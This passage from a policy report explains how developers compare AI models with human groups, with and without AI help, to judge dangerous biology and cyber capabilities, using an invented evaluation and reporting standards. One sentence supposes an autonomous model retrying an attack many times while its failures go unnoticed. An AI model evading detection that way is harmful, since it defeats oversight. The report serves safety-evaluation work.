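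So losing to a capable group is not evidence that a model is safe, even though beating one is evidence of danger. Giving the group AI makes the model more likely to lose. Suppose the dangerous level, *d*, is 0.50, and that over three years the best models score 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75 on their own, while experts with the previous year's AI average 0.60, 0.72 and 0.84. The models lose every year but pass the dangerous level in the second. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect when developers compare models only with one another, because steadily improving comparison models can hide how capable they have all become.

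A comparison with AI-assisted people is more useful when the harm depends on beating an opponent. If an attacking model finds software flaws more slowly than defenders who use AI, the defenders may have fixed most of the flaws before the model finds them. This holds only where defenders actually use those tools, and an attacker can look for an organisation that doesn't.

### Matching the comparison to the threat

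For a novice with no other AI, the evaluator should compare novices without AI to novices with the new model. Someone with several chatbots may still be in this position if they all refuse to help with a weapon and the person doesn't know how to run an open model. OpenAI's 2021 baseline makes nearly the same comparison. The developer can claim inability only if novices stay below the dangerous level even when they use the model. The invented evaluation included no novices, and its expert scores are a poor substitute because an expert can recognise bad advice that a novice would follow.

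If attackers already have open-weight models, the developer should measure marginal risk by comparing people who use existing AI with people who use the new model. The developer should present a small difference between the groups as an argument about added risk, not as evidence that the model lacks the skill, because both groups might be above the dangerous level.

This kind of reasoning appears in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code exempts a model from the security measures against theft if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. The exemption doesn't depend on whether the downloadable model is safe.

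When the threat is a model acting alone, human averages give only a rough idea of how hard the work is. The model may be able to try many times. If it succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50, provided that its failures don't alert anyone. A person who succeeds 60% of the time would look far more capable if only averages were compared. McCaslin and colleagues therefore expect a model's maximum score to be informative as well as its mean. The evaluator should also give the model the tools it would have in real use, which might include other AI models.

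### Testing several groups side by side

A developer concerned about more than one of these threats could test several groups at once. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone helps show whether people contribute anything or just pass on its answers. To separate the new model's effect from that of older models, the developer would also need a group of people using existing AI.

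In the invented evaluation, the full results might look like this:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 0.33 |
| Experts with last year's AI | 0.60 |
| Experts with the new model | 0.66 |
| Last year's model alone | 0.43 |
| New model alone | 0.45 |

AI raises the experts' average score by 0.33, with 0.27 coming from last year's AI and another 0.06 from the new model. The 0.06 gain is three times the 0.02 difference between the two models working alone, so comparing only the models would have understated the effect of the release. Whether 0.06 matters depends on the score at which the capability becomes dangerous. If some especially difficult attack requires a score of 0.63, the new model raises the average expert above that threshold.

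Vaccaro and colleagues summarise such results with two ratios. Here *H* is the score of people alone, *AI* is the score of the model alone, and *HAI* is the score of people with the model:

$$U = \frac{HAI}{H}, \qquad S = \frac{HAI}{\max(H,\,AI)}$$

For the new model, the uplift ratio *U* is 0.66 / 0.33 = 2.0, and the synergy ratio *S* is 0.66 / 0.45, or about 1.5. An *S* above 1 means people and the model do better together than either does alone. With last year's AI as the starting point, the uplift ratio would be only 1.1.

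The uplift ratio, *U*, is easy to understand but awkward as a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest making a study large enough to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, such as a *U* of 5. On a test with a maximum score of 1, experts who average 0.33 without AI can't reach a *U* of 5, because even a perfect score with AI would give them only 3. Only a group that averages 0.20 or less without AI can reach it. When people score zero without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given them a new capability.

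To make the groups comparable, evaluators should assign people at random, give everyone the same tasks, time and pay, and hide each person's group from the graders. They also need to define carefully which tools the comparison group can use. In Amazon's study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues define material uplift relative to "other publicly available research or tools", which could include other AI models. But participants without the test model had only a traditional search engine, so the study couldn't show what the model added beyond existing AI.

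### What the design costs and what it can't measure

The comparison between existing AI and the new model needs the most people. A developer can't show that two models help equally just by failing to find a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an *equivalence test*, which checks whether any difference lies within limits chosen in advance. If the models really do help equally, the number of people needed in each group for a 95% chance of showing it is roughly:

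$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.96)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of people's scores and *δ* is the largest difference the developer is willing to ignore. With *σ* = 0.25 and *δ* = 0.10, each group needs 163 people. About 15 per group would be enough to detect the total gain of 0.33 from AI.

At ABC-Bench's rate of $200 per expert, three groups of 163 experts would cost about $98,000 in fees for one task. A large developer could pay that, but finding 489 qualified biologists would be much harder. ABC-Bench had 9 to 13 per task. Novices are easier to recruit, but laboratory work is expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million with only two groups of about 77.

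Published advice also conflicts on how strong the evidence has to be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, to avoid false discoveries. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05 and want a 95% chance of detecting a real effect, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. A small trial with 59 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% at the 0.05 level, but only about a 50% chance at 0.005. The stricter level suits a scientist who wants to announce that AI helps people, but it makes it easier for a developer to get the result it wants if it hopes to report that its model doesn't.

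Time is another limit. Vaccaro and colleagues expect large studies to take months, and Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that running laboratory studies like theirs for every new release isn't viable. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Active Site's participants spent about twice that long in the laboratory.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This could save a lot of money. But each model tested with people provides only one data point for a given kind of task, and the predictions would be least reliable for a model stronger than any in the earlier trials.

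Adding groups also doesn't make the proxy task more realistic. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks, and suggest requiring the proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation. A proxy that barely passed would leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the real attack could differ from the proxy more than the similar tasks did.

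### What reporting standards require

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to state which resources baseliners could use, so readers of a report that follows it should be able to tell an unaided baseline from an AI-assisted one. It also comes close to asking for the dangerous level, since developers should state which scores would be compelling evidence that a model has or lacks a capability, explain why, and say when they chose those scores. The timing matters because, in the invented evaluation, a developer who waited for the results could choose 0.60 as its threshold and announce that the model had fallen short.

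STREAM's scoring criteria cover benchmark tests and not uplift trials, but an appendix offers preliminary advice on trials. In it, McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants can contaminate a control group by using AI features in search engines or chatbots "after hours", and ask evaluators to report what they did to prevent this.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025 (o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to see how far company practice matched it. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies weren't trying to follow it. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. In particular, no company said concretely in its report what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

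The reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 gave human scores for the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed steady progress but not how the model compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the report's six biology and chemistry results, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was unequal because the experts had taken the harder version of the test. Reed and colleagues believe reporting has generally become more detailed over time, but they reviewed only these three reports.

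The European code is much less specific about people. Developers who sign it must tell the EU's AI Office how a model's scores compare with human baselines "where applicable", but the code doesn't specify who the people should be, which tools they may use, or when they should do the work. Any of the human baselines in the invented evaluation could therefore satisfy this requirement. The rules for testing the model are stricter. Developers must elicit at least as much capability from it as the relevant attackers could, and test it with tools that match those it is likely to have in use.

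The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also lets developers skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. However, developers may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, which might include a rise from 0.43 to 0.45.

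Without limits on which models can serve as the reference, this exemption could let risk rise gradually with each release. The code requires a reference model to have gone through the full risk assessment or to have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, so a model that used the exemption can't become the reference for the next one. Developers must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail. If the argument relies on a human baseline, they could list a change in the tools people use.

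In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far concentrated on automated tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026 and said NIST expects to cover other types of evaluation later. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, from August 2026, presents a draft of a general method for organisations to design tests around their own objectives. Neither announcement requires human comparisons.

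International guidance also leaves the starting point open. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing bodies, described uplift as an improvement over a "status quo" such as the internet, but an evaluator still has to decide whether that status quo includes chatbots. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many of the thresholds these tests are meant to inform also don't specify whether the human baseline is AI-assisted.

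### When models beat every human group

If the next model in the invented evaluation scored 0.70 on its own, it would beat every group of experts, including those with AI, so the test couldn't support a claim of inability even with better baselines. Checking more carefully for secret AI use wouldn't help either, since cheating usually raises the human scores.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that a human baseline may be uninformative once weaker models score well above experts. In that case, they ask the developer to explain this and provide another reference point, such as thresholds set by a panel of specialists. In their hypothetical example, eight biosecurity experts discuss the question over three rounds and agree that scores of 45% to 65% are moderately concerning and scores above that are highly concerning. The panel estimates the dangerous score directly, without assuming that it matches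 some group's average. But its members have to guess how scores on a safe test relate to success in a real attack.

A developer could also write harder tasks that models still fail, but failure on them shows inability only if the harm requires the skills they test. A model that can't solve a problem that has defeated every virologist may still be able to help someone make a known virus that virologists could make before they had AI. Evaluators can check for this by giving the new tasks to people who can do the dangerous work. If those people also fail, the tasks are too hard to show that a model can't do that work.
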